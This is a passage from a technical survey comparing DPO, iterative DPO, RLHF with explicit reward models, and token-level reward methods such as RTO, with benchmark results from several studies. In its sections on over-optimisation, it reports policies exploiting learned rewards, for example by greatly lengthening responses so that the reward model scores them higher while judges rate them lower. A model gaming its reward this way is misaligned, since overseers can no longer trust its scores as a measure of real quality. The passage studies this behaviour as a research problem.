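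So a model can learn to verify through its implicit reward without learning to generate, and its double role did not reduce its accuracy in this task. But this was a single artificial task, in which the test networks came from the same random process as the training networks and every response used the same ten point labels. The experiment therefore did not test new wording, the condition under which Razin and colleagues found implicit rewards weakest. It rules out the simple form of the rival explanation, but a weaker form remains possible, in which some kinds of preference are harder to learn when a model has to express them as token probabilities.

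### Scoring a policy's own responses

The choice of scorer matters in practice in iterative DPO, which trains on fresh responses without using PPO. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a scorer rates them, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses form a new preference pair. A round of DPO on these pairs produces the next policy. Researchers can change the scorer and keep everything else the same.

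Lin and colleagues did this with Gemma-2B and eight responses per prompt, after training both scorers on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval, the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 5.88% at the start and 10.09% after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds with the explicit reward model raised it to 13.56% and then 13.86%, while two with the implicit reward raised it to 11.02% and then 11.13%. The total gains over ordinary DPO were therefore 3.8 and 1.0 points, but they come from one model on one benchmark, with no figures for the variation between runs. Whether better ranking generally produces better policies has to be judged by comparing complete training methods.

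Note that the implicit reward did produce some improvement. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, obtained much more from it. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already been through DPO and uses no outside scorer. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ ranks them after a deduction for length:

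$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y)=\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\alpha\,|y| .$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of characters in the response. Without the deduction, the winners in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to bring the average difference close to zero. They also mixed the new pairs with pairs from the original dataset, a technique called experience replay, so that training on its own judgements would not make the model drift too far. After each round the current policy became the new reference model, and they used its implicit reward to label the next batch.

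Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr-7B-beta, and from 18.20% to 27.55% for a version of Llama-3-8B. More DPO on the original pairs raised Zephyr's win rate to only 13.40% after one round, and it fell to 4.96% after two.

The length deduction accounts for much of this. In the first round with Zephyr, the implicit reward alone gave 13.32%. Adding only the deduction raised this to 18.88%, adding only the replay raised it to 15.92%, and adding both raised it to 19.03%. Lin and colleagues did not correct their implicit reward for length, and they computed it once, from the first DPO model, instead of updating it each round. Either difference could help explain their smaller gain. Chen and colleagues found no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

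These results are consistent with the finding that explicit reward models rank responses better. A scorer that is right more often than not can still improve a policy, and the main DICE experiments did not include an explicit reward model for comparison. In an experiment by Swamy and colleagues, a DPO model improved its win rate by filtering its own summaries, but an explicit model still ranked those summaries considerably better.

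One DICE experiment conflicts with the others. Chen and colleagues compared three scorers with GPT-4o's judgements on 500 pairs of responses written by Zephyr. Zephyr's own implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs. An explicit reward model with the same starting model and training data agreed on 62.4%, and an external one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that an implicit reward has an advantage when it evaluates its own model's output.

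The choice of pairs probably helped the implicit reward. Chen and colleagues drew them from the dataset that DICE built in its first round, where each pair consists of the best and worst of 16 responses according to the length-adjusted implicit reward. The two responses in each pair therefore differ widely on that reward, and scorers tend to be more accurate when the difference is wide. The explicit models were not used to select the pairs. A fairer test would draw pairs at random from the policy's responses.

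Evidence from *D2PO* (2024) suggests that it also matters whether the scorer is separate from the policy. *D2PO* collected new preference labels during training and used them to update a scorer, which then labelled further responses. The scorer worked about equally well whether it was an explicit reward model or a separate DPO model. When the policy scored its own responses through its implicit reward, training failed to converge on two of four synthetic tasks and went poorly on a third, but gave the best result on the fourth. According to the paper, the failures probably occurred because a policy that trains on its own mistaken labels becomes a worse judge. The similar results for the two separate scorers agree with what Lin and colleagues saw on familiar data, because the new labels kept both scorers trained on responses similar to those they had to rate.

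In the same experiments, an explicit reward model that received no new labels generally became less accurate on the policy's current responses as the policy changed. On some tasks, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

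## Policies trained with a reward model compared with policies trained by DPO

A scorer that ranks responses more accurately is useful mainly if it leads to a better policy. To test this, researchers usually train one policy with a reward model and fresh responses, train another by DPO on a fixed dataset, and have a judge compare their answers. According to Swamy and colleagues, academic, industrial and open-source comparisons have consistently favoured the policy trained with a reward model. For example, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with offline DPO. These two methods differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the reward model's effect. None of the comparisons below use dense rewards, because every reward in them is for a whole response.

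### Why the two methods should agree

Under ideal conditions, including unlimited data, RLHF and DPO have the same best policy. Swamy and colleagues proved a version of this result that holds for any dataset. It assumes that the explicit reward model can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the policy network can represent that optimum. Both methods then search the same set of reward functions for the one that makes the labels most probable, and they reach the same policy because converting that function into a policy loses nothing.

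If several reward functions fit the labels equally well, the two methods have the same set of solutions but may reach different ones. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Judges compare only A with B and prefer A three times out of four. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A three times as probable as B. Probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% therefore minimise the loss, and so do 15%, 5% and 80%.

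The explicit reward model has no labels for C either, but RLHF would reach the 80% policy only if that model scored C about 3.5 points above B, and it scores A only 1.1 points above B. PPO would also sample C during training, score it and apply the KL penalty to its increased probability. DPO does none of this, so when the preference data doesn't cover C, its probability changes only as a side effect of the updates to A and B. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need preference data with better coverage than online methods, because they cannot otherwise keep the policy close to the reference model.

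RLHF also depends on how well the data cover the reward model's features. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved that, with a linear reward model and good enough coverage, the policy's generalisation error has an upper bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the sample size $n$. This bound does not show that RLHF generalises better than DPO.

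The methods can also produce different policies because of limits on what the networks can represent. If the policy network cannot represent the ideal distribution, DPO produces the policy whose implicit reward best fits the labelled pairs, while RLHF produces the one with the best balance of reward and KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the reward model is too simple to represent the judges' preferences, RLHF trains the policy on an inaccurate reward, and DPO may do better.

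One well-known objection to DPO applies equally to RLHF. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that if a reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, DPO and a broad family of related losses cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones. For example, if judges prefer one response to another three times out of four, and the reference model already produces the two at odds of three to one, DPO with $\beta=1$ multiplies those odds by three, giving nine to one. The RLHF optimum is also nine to one, because it too multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward. The fault is in the objective that the two methods share, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

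### A condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, let

$$\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x),$$

which is positive when the policy $\pi$ makes the winner more probable. If $\Delta r$ is the winner's lead in true reward, the RLHF-optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

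$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair in the data.

In an invented pair that fails the condition, the reference model makes the loser 20 times as probable as the winner, so $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=-3$. The winner's reward is higher by 0.2, which means 55% of judges would pick it. With $\beta=0.1$, this difference adds $0.2/0.1=2$, so $\delta_{\pi^*}=-1$. The policy that maximises RLHF's objective therefore still makes the loser 2.7 times as probable as the winner, because the judges' preference is too weak to justify moving further from the reference model.

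If we train with DPO on one label for this pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1(\delta+3))$, which keeps falling as $\delta$ rises. DPO therefore has no finite optimum here, and with enough training $\delta$ would rise past −1, then past zero, without limit.

| Training signal for the pair | Optimal $\delta$ | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the true reward | −1 | No |
| DPO with many labels, 55% for the winner | −1 | No |
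| DPO with a single label | Infinite | No |
| DPO with a single label, if the reference model had $\delta=+1$ | Infinite | Yes |

The theorem is too strong as stated, because in the second row the optima coincide although the condition fails. If DPO is trained on labels in their true proportions, its loss is lowest where $\sigma(0.1(\delta+3))=0.55$, which again gives $\delta=-1$. In the last row the condition holds, since the RLHF optimum would be +3, but DPO's optimum is infinite. This happens because a single label is treated as certain. An explicit reward model that fitted the same label perfectly would also have an unlimited reward gap. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues note that DPO's algebra holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and attribute the difference to DPO's infinite optimum.

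The condition does identify pairs on which an RLHF-optimal policy would disagree with the judges, and on such pairs DPO may stop too early. For example, moving $\delta$ from −3 to −0.5 reduces the DPO loss but still leaves the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs in a dataset based on UltraFeedback, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and $\beta=0.1$. The reward contributed 0.20 to $\delta$ on average, while the reference model's values of $\delta$ had a standard deviation of 46.69. For a pair that starts one standard deviation below zero, the weight in DPO's gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally probable.

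That spread may partly reflect answer length rather than the reference model being poor at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long answer usually has a much lower total than a short one, however good it is. Many of the failures may be pairs in which the preferred answer is longer.

The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), requires the preferred response's implicit reward to exceed the rejected one's by an extra margin. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 25.09% to 26.57%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.9% to 32.6%. The researchers also made weaker reference models by fine-tuning Llama on 20%, 30% or 40% of the rejected responses. Starting from these, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The margin clearly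 helps when the starting model is poor, but the experiments did not include an RLHF-trained policy, so they do not test the claim about equivalence.

### How a reward model can help without adding information

A reward model trained on a set of preference pairs cannot contain more information about the judges than the pairs do. Sampling from the policy adds none either, since the labels on the new responses come from that reward model. Swamy and colleagues support this point with the data processing inequality, the information theory theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but never create it. On this view, RLHF takes more steps than DPO to reach the same result and may lose information in the process.

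In one experiment, Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts performed better when training used a separate reward model than when the policy learned directly from human-labelled pairs. Both arms used DPO as the optimiser, so PPO could not explain the difference. The offline arm trained on the human-labelled pairs. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, an explicit reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human labels as the offline policy. Both arms used the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps.

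GPT-4o preferred the online policies across three training runs. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. To check that the gain did not merely reflect GPT-4o's preferences, the researchers computed a training objective that combines the likelihood of the preference data with a KL penalty, and found that the extra online round improved it too.

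They then tested whether online training works because it holds the policy closer to the reference model. The gap remained when both arms had the same regularisation, and earlier work that added an explicit KL penalty to DPO had not closed it completely either. They also tested whether extra samples make the optimisation easier even though they carry no new information, much as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier to solve. Adding prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data nearly tripled the online training set but hardly changed the win rate.

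They favour the explanation that a simple reward is easier to learn than its optimal policy. Razin and colleagues rejected this asymmetry as an explanation for poor ranking. In their maze example, a model can learn the reward by learning only that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, whereas learning the policy directly requires examples that determine the right direction at every square.

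Swamy and colleagues also proved that, if the relevant optima lie within the model classes, RLHF with a simple reward model gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to the preference data while allowing only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The reward model thus restricts which policies can be learned, and a good restriction can improve generalisation from limited data without adding information.

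This explanation depends on training finding simple rewards, because the reward model's network is as large as the policy's and could represent complicated ones. The researchers rely on other findings that large networks tend to learn simple functions first. Their direct evidence comes only from summarisation, and they describe the explanation as the one their tests undermined least.

### Fresh responses and the reward model

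Unlike offline DPO, online DPO trains on the policy's own responses and takes its labels from a reward model. An experiment by Swamy and colleagues helps separate the effects of these two differences. They replaced the human-labelled dataset, whose summaries came from a variety of policies, with summaries from the fine-tuned starting policy alone, and used GPT-4o to choose the winners. Offline DPO on this dataset did about as well as online DPO from the same starting policy.

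In this version, both arms trained on responses from the starting policy, and the online advantage in the first round disappeared. This suggests much of the first-round gain in the main experiment came from the source of the responses. The test is imperfect because the labeller changed along with the responses, and GPT-4o was also the judge.

A further round of online training after offline DPO still improved the policy. The policy had changed by then, and the original dataset had no labels for its new responses. The reward model supplies those labels without more human work. In principle, the optimal policy for a known reward can be calculated without sampling, but for language models the calculation involves far too many possible responses.

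The quality of the scorer matters too. In the iterative DPO experiment by Lin and colleagues, where both versions sampled fresh responses, the explicit reward model produced a gain almost four times that of the implicit reward. Fresh responses and a good scorer therefore both seem to help. They also depend on each other, because new responses are of no use without labels and a reward model is of little use if training is limited to the original pairs.

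### Mixed results from 2026

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B with several methods on prompts from HH-RLHF. The win rates below are percentages against each model's original instruction-tuned version.

| Starting point | Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0 | 50.1 |
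| Original model | DPO | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| Original model | Direct reward | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | Direct reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |

After supervised fine-tuning, DPO did better than direct reward training on Qwen and much worse on Gemma. When training started from the original models, direct reward training did better on both. The study therefore does not support a general ranking of the two methods.

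The comparison is also looser than the names suggest. The researchers took only prompts from HH-RLHF, not its human preferences. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers for fine-tuning, half for adults and half for children. DPO used the same answers as the preferred ones and paired them with saved answers from Qwen as the rejected ones. It did this even when training Gemma, so Gemma learned to avoid another model's mistakes.

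"Direct reward" here means a score from Gemma-3-27B, which rated each response for helpfulness and harmlessness without having been trained on preference pairs for that purpose. The policy learned from these scores through GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so every token in a response gets the same advantage.

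The DPO and GRPO arms differed in the source of feedback (GPT-5.1's answers or Gemma's ratings), sampling, optimiser and number of training steps (250 for DPO and 1,250 for GRPO). The rating model comes from the same family as the Gemma policy, which may have helped that policy, though the study does not test this.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers excluded ties, the pairs on which its verdict changed. The reversal remains if each tie counts as half a win. The fine-tuned Qwen then scores 77% with DPO and 70% with direct reward, while the fine-tuned Gemma scores 53% with DPO and 67% with direct reward. However, each result comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

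A third method in the study, PARED, shows the reward's effect more clearly because, like direct reward training, it uses GRPO on fresh responses. PARED learns a reward that separates GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's, using eight features such as helpfulness, topic and length, and updates it as the policy changes. After supervised fine-tuning, PARED reached 85.8% on Qwen and 61.8% on Gemma. Compared with direct reward training, changing the reward while keeping on-policy sampling improved Qwen's result by 12 points and reduced Gemma's by 14. Neither on-policy sampling nor an explicit reward guarantees a good result, because much depends on whether the reward suits the policy.

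In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained a much higher score with an explicit reward model. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), changes how PPO limits each update. PPO bases the limit on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so it blocks further increases for a rare token that has gone from 0.001% to 0.1%, but can let a common one fall from 99% to 80%, a far larger shift in the distribution. The version of DPPO they used for preference training bases the limit on the absolute change in probability instead.

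They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 results in per cent.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.39 | 69.38 |
| GRPO | 77.05 | 72.20 |
| DPPO | 80.90 | 79.93 |

This 80.90% can't be fairly compared with the 25.09% that DPO reached in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, because the policies started at different levels. Their policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, started at 13.47%, while Qwen3-4B scored 59.39% before any of this training. The gains, 21.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 11.6 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, aren't comparable either. A point may be easier to gain at one level than at another, and the two models had been trained differently beforehand, so they may have had different amounts left to learn from preference data. The sources of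 feedback also differed.

The choice of judge can change scores considerably. CPO scored 26.57% in the main test by Yang and colleagues and 33.97% at the same setting in a later test with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Qi and colleagues did not include a DPO policy, so their results don't show how much of DPPO's score comes from RLHF. Measuring that would require training the same Qwen model by DPO with the same prompts and feedback. Their comparison isolates the effect of the update rule, which accounts for DPPO's 3.85-point lead over GRPO.

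GRPO raised the length-controlled win rate by almost 18 points but the raw win rate by less than 3, while its answers became 44% shorter. Much of its length-controlled gain therefore came from winning about as often with shorter answers. DPPO raised both rates by more than 10 points.

### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

Qi and colleagues reported the DPPO policy from step 150, although training continued after that. Between steps 150 and 450, the learned reward rose from 51.3 to 70.3, but the later policies scored lower on AlpacaEval 2. This is typical over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to produce responses that are scored higher by the reward model but rated lower by the judge. Because the researchers used the benchmark to choose the checkpoint, the 80.90% may be somewhat optimistic.

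Wiliński and colleagues traced a similar failure to response length. In one run, they fixed PARED's reward after its initial fit and continued to train the policy on fresh responses. The reward had positive weights on length for both adults and children, so the policy could raise its score by writing more. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while GPT-5.1's answers averaged 532. By the end, the fixed reward scored a GPT-5.1 answer above a policy response in only about 8% of comparisons.

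With reward updates during training, responses averaged 648 tokens at the end. The win rate against the original model was 85.8% with updates and 58.1% without them. Removing length from the features also solved the problem, and fixed and updated rewards then gave similar results (83.7% and 84.6%).

Both versions trained on-policy, so fresh sampling did not prevent over-optimisation. It can even make the problem worse, because a policy that keeps trying new responses has more chances to find ones whose reward is too high. Correcting the reward on the policy's current output did help in this experiment. *D2PO* similarly found that reward models without new labels became less accurate as the policy changed.

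DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise its implicit reward. With one label per pair, the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards, and it always falls as that margin grows. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training lowers the winner's log-probability by 5 and the loser's by 25. The implicit rewards are then −0.5 and −2.5, the margin is 2, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 88%. The loss has fallen substantially, even though the winner is now only 1/148 as probable as it was under the reference model.

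The lost probability must go to other responses, which may not be in the dataset. In the example with three responses, it would go to C. PPO would sample such a response and the reward model would score it, rightly or wrongly, whereas DPO would never generate it during training. Yang and colleagues cite Fisch and colleagues (2024), who showed that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite size and often leave even preferred responses with almost no probability. This may be why Zephyr's win rate fell sharply when Chen and colleagues kept training it by DPO on its original pairs.

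With a single label per pair, the DPO loss has no finite optimum for any positive $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ does not remove the problem. In RLHF, $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves from the reference model as long as the reward model's scores are finite, because the KL penalty eventually outweighs any further gain in reward. An explicit reward model can also exaggerate the gap between two responses if it trains on the same labels for too long. But developers usually stop training it after one pass through the data, so the gap no longer grows while the policy trains.

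## Reinforced Token Optimization, which uses a DPO model as a per-token reward

In the comparisons of RLHF and DPO above, the policies learned from one score per response. Zhong and colleagues proposed Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which still uses PPO on newly sampled responses but gives a reward at every token. RTO first trains a DPO model, then uses the log-ratio between that model and the reference model as the reward for training a second policy with PPO.

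The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the log-ratios in a response, so using each one as a reward for its token needs a justification. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, and Zhong and colleagues independently arrived at the same justification.

### What one token's log-ratio measures

We can treat writing a response as a series of decisions. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The policy picks the next token $y_t$, which is appended to give $s_{t+1}$. Suppose that each token has a reward $r(s_t,y_t)$ and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the sum of the token rewards as a response's score. If only the last token has a nonzero reward, this is the usual sequence-level reward.

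Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the most that a policy can expect to earn from there to the end, net of the KL penalty. It is zero once the response has ended. The optimal policy favours tokens that earn a high reward or lead to a state of high value:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the tilted distribution from the derivation of DPO, applied to one token at a time, with $V^*(s_t)$ doing the work of the partition function. Taking logarithms gives

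$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

A token's log-ratio, times $\beta$, is therefore its reward plus the change it makes to the expected future reward. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the optimal advantage. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) uses it under that name to train small models.

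Now add up the terms for a whole response. The value $V^*(s_2)$ appears with a plus sign at the first token and a minus sign at the second, $V^*(s_3)$ with a plus at the second and a minus at the third, and so on. The sum telescopes, leaving

$$\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)-V^*(s_1).$$

The remaining value depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the left-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula then gives exactly the DPO loss. An ideally trained DPO model is therefore the optimal policy for a token-level reward, even though its training data contained no token labels.

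In the toy example, the chosen response had token rewards of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4. If judges care only about the finished text, the response earns nothing until its last token, and each token reward is a change in its expected final score. The first token raised the expected score by 0.6, the second lowered it by 0.2, and the final score was 0.4 above the score expected after the second token. This is the argument for counting −0.2 against the second token. It applies to an ideal DPO model, which would give every possible response the right total. A real DPO model has fitted the totals of a limited set of pairs, and many different ways of dividing those totals among the tokens fit equally well.

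### Why the split is not unique

Even an ideal model cannot recover which token rewards the judges had in mind. Take any function $\Phi$ of the text so far and define

$$r'(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

The added terms telescope too. If $\Phi$ is zero at the prompt and after the last token, every response keeps the same total reward, so the preferences stay the same. Adding such terms is called reward shaping, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the optimal policy also stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues proved that a DPO model can express an equivalent of any token-level reward, up to shaping. But comparisons of whole responses cannot distinguish between equivalent rewards.

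In the toy example, let $\Phi$ be −0.6 after the first token and −0.4 after the second. The rewards 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4 then become 0, 0 and 0.8. The dense and sparse rewards are shaped versions of each other, so they have the same optimal policy. In theory, then, giving the same total reward earlier can make the best policy easier to find but cannot improve it.

Evidence that real DPO models assign credit to tokens sensibly is mostly anecdotal. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries, then edited a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The token rewards changed mainly at the words that were now wrong. The researchers call this qualitative evidence and say a larger study is needed.

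They also ran an indirect test. By the same telescoping argument, the most probable response under an optimal policy is also the one with the highest reward net of the KL penalty. Beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, should therefore improve a DPO model's output. Using five candidates raised the win rate by 10–15%, but with more, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers take as a sign of over-optimisation.

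### The algorithm

RTO needs a set of preference pairs and a reference model, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Train a DPO model $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ on the pairs, starting from the reference model.
2. Train a small explicit reward model on the same pairs.
3. Take a batch of prompts and sample a response to each from the current policy.
4. Run $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over each response and compute a reward for every token.
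5. Update the policy with PPO, then return to step 3 with new prompts.

For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward in step 4 is

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases}0 & t<T,\\ \beta_3\,r(x,y) & t=T.\end{cases}$$

The first term is the dense reward, the second is PPO's usual KL penalty, and the third is the explicit reward model's score for the whole response. In the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues used a reward model of only 1 billion parameters for a policy of 8 billion, but gave its score the full weight of $\beta_3=1$. The other coefficients were $\beta_1=0.05$ and $\beta_2=0.01$.

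The explicit score is meant to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short. An identity in *From r to Q* suggests why they might. The DPO log-ratio is negative when averaged over the tokens that the reference model would choose, because that average equals minus a KL divergence. Extra tokens therefore tend to reduce the reward early in training, when the policy still resembles the reference model. The log-ratio is positive when averaged over the DPO model's own choices, so a policy that has moved towards the DPO model can increase its reward by writing more.

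The coefficients have another consequence. Leave out the explicit score, and the policy that maximises RTO's reward is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

With an exponent of 5, the policy moves in the same direction as the DPO model but five times as far. Ideal DPO would reach the same policy with $\beta=0.02$ instead of the researchers' 0.1. RTO and its own DPO model therefore differ in the strength of the KL penalty as well as in the algorithm.

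### Reward still to come

PPO evaluates each token by the reward from that token onwards, compared with the critic's prediction. The table shows this quantity for the chosen response in the toy example, without the KL penalty, the explicit score or the rescaling by $\beta_1$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dense, still to come | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
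| Sparse reward | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sparse, still to come | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under the sparse reward, all three tokens have the same return of 0.8, so only the critic's estimates can distinguish them. Under the dense reward, the second token's return drops to 0.2 because it excludes the first token's reward of 0.6.

A dense reward of this kind helps only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate, because a perfect critic would remove the difference between dense and sparse rewards. Suppose the correct forecast before the second token is 0.6 when the reward is sparse. When the reward is dense, the correct forecast is 0, because the 0.6 was already given at the first token. The second token does 0.2 better than forecast in both cases.

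Training on long responses depends heavily on the critic. These experiments use $\lambda=0.95$, so an unexpectedly good score at the last token shrinks to $0.95^{100}$ of its size, or about 0.6%, by the time it reaches a token 100 places earlier. The rest of the signal has to pass through the critic's predictions, which may be poor for much of the training.

### A counting argument for token rewards

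Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dense rewards. They suppose an ideal language model $\pi^*$ that assigns higher probability to better responses, and a learner that has to find the most probable response. Each response has $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$. For each response it submits, the learner receives either the log-probability of the whole response under $\pi^*$ or the log-probability of each token.

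A learner that sees only the total reward for each response may have to try all $A^H$ responses, where $A$ is the vocabulary size and $H$ is the response length in tokens. With token rewards, there is a procedure that needs to try at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$, where $\xi$ is chosen so that at least one response has a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more. For example, with a vocabulary of 10 tokens, responses of 5 tokens and a response with a probability of at least 1%, $\xi$ is 2, and the count falls from 100,000 to 1,000.

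The saving comes from ignoring every response whose opening has a probability below $A^{-\xi}$. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their running total cannot rise as a response gets longer, and no continuation can bring the probability back above that threshold.

RTO doesn't meet these conditions. The proof requires exact token rewards from the ideal model, but RTO's come from a trained DPO model and contain errors. They are also log-ratios, which can be positive. In the toy example, the running total falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then rises to 0.8, so a learner that discarded openings after a bad token could miss a good response.

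The argument also compares two exhaustive searches, but PPO doesn't search exhaustively. It starts from a capable language model and generalises from one response to others. For real text, even the smaller count is too many responses to try. If the best response has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and the vocabulary has 128,000, then $\xi$ is about 5.7 and the bound is about $10^{34}$ responses. The result shows that token feedback can contain much more information than a total, but not how much RTO should gain.

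A second theorem covers a version of RTO that lowers its reward estimates where data are sparse. If the true token reward is linear in known features and the data cover the optimal policy's responses, the error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem does not compare this version with one that uses a sequence-level reward, and the practical algorithm does not lower its estimates this way.

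### Results on Llama-3-8B

Zhong and colleagues started every method from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates in per cent. The style-controlled Arena-Hard figure corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
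|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |

RTO scored highest in every column, with a lead over PPO of 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard after the corrections. SimPO came within 1.6 points of RTO on AlpacaEval 2 with a fixed dataset, no reward model and no dense reward, so that benchmark alone would give little reason to credit token rewards. On Arena-Hard, however, SimPO was almost 6 points behind RTO.

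The researchers also trained PPO and RTO on fractions of the data. Within one pass, RTO matched PPO's best AlpacaEval 2 result with about one eighth of the data and kept improving as they added more, while PPO levelled off early and ended lower. It is unclear from the description whether the DPO model had also seen only an eighth of the pairs. If it had seen them all, RTO reduced the number of prompts needed for reinforcement learning but not the number of preference labels, which are usually more expensive.

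### Separating density from the extra reward model

RTO and PPO differ in more than the density of their rewards. Only RTO uses a DPO model. PPO's explicit reward model had 8 billion parameters and RTO's had 1 billion, and each critic started as a copy of its reward model. The learning rates also differed slightly. Three variants of RTO help to separate the effects of these differences.

| Variant | Where the reward falls | Total for a response | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
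|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | Every token | DPO reward plus explicit score | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | End of each sentence | The same | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | Last token | The same | 21.09 | 13.1 |
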